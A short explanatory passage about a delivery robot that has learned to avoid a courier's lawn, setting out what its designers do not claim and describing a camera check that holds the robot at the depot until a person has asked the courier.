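The designers do not claim to know why the courier avoids the lawn or how much she dislikes it. They also do not claim that the robot would be safe on ice or in another yard, or that it would act correctly if builders blocked every route except the one across the grass. In that case, the morning camera check should keep the robot at the depot until someone has asked the courier.
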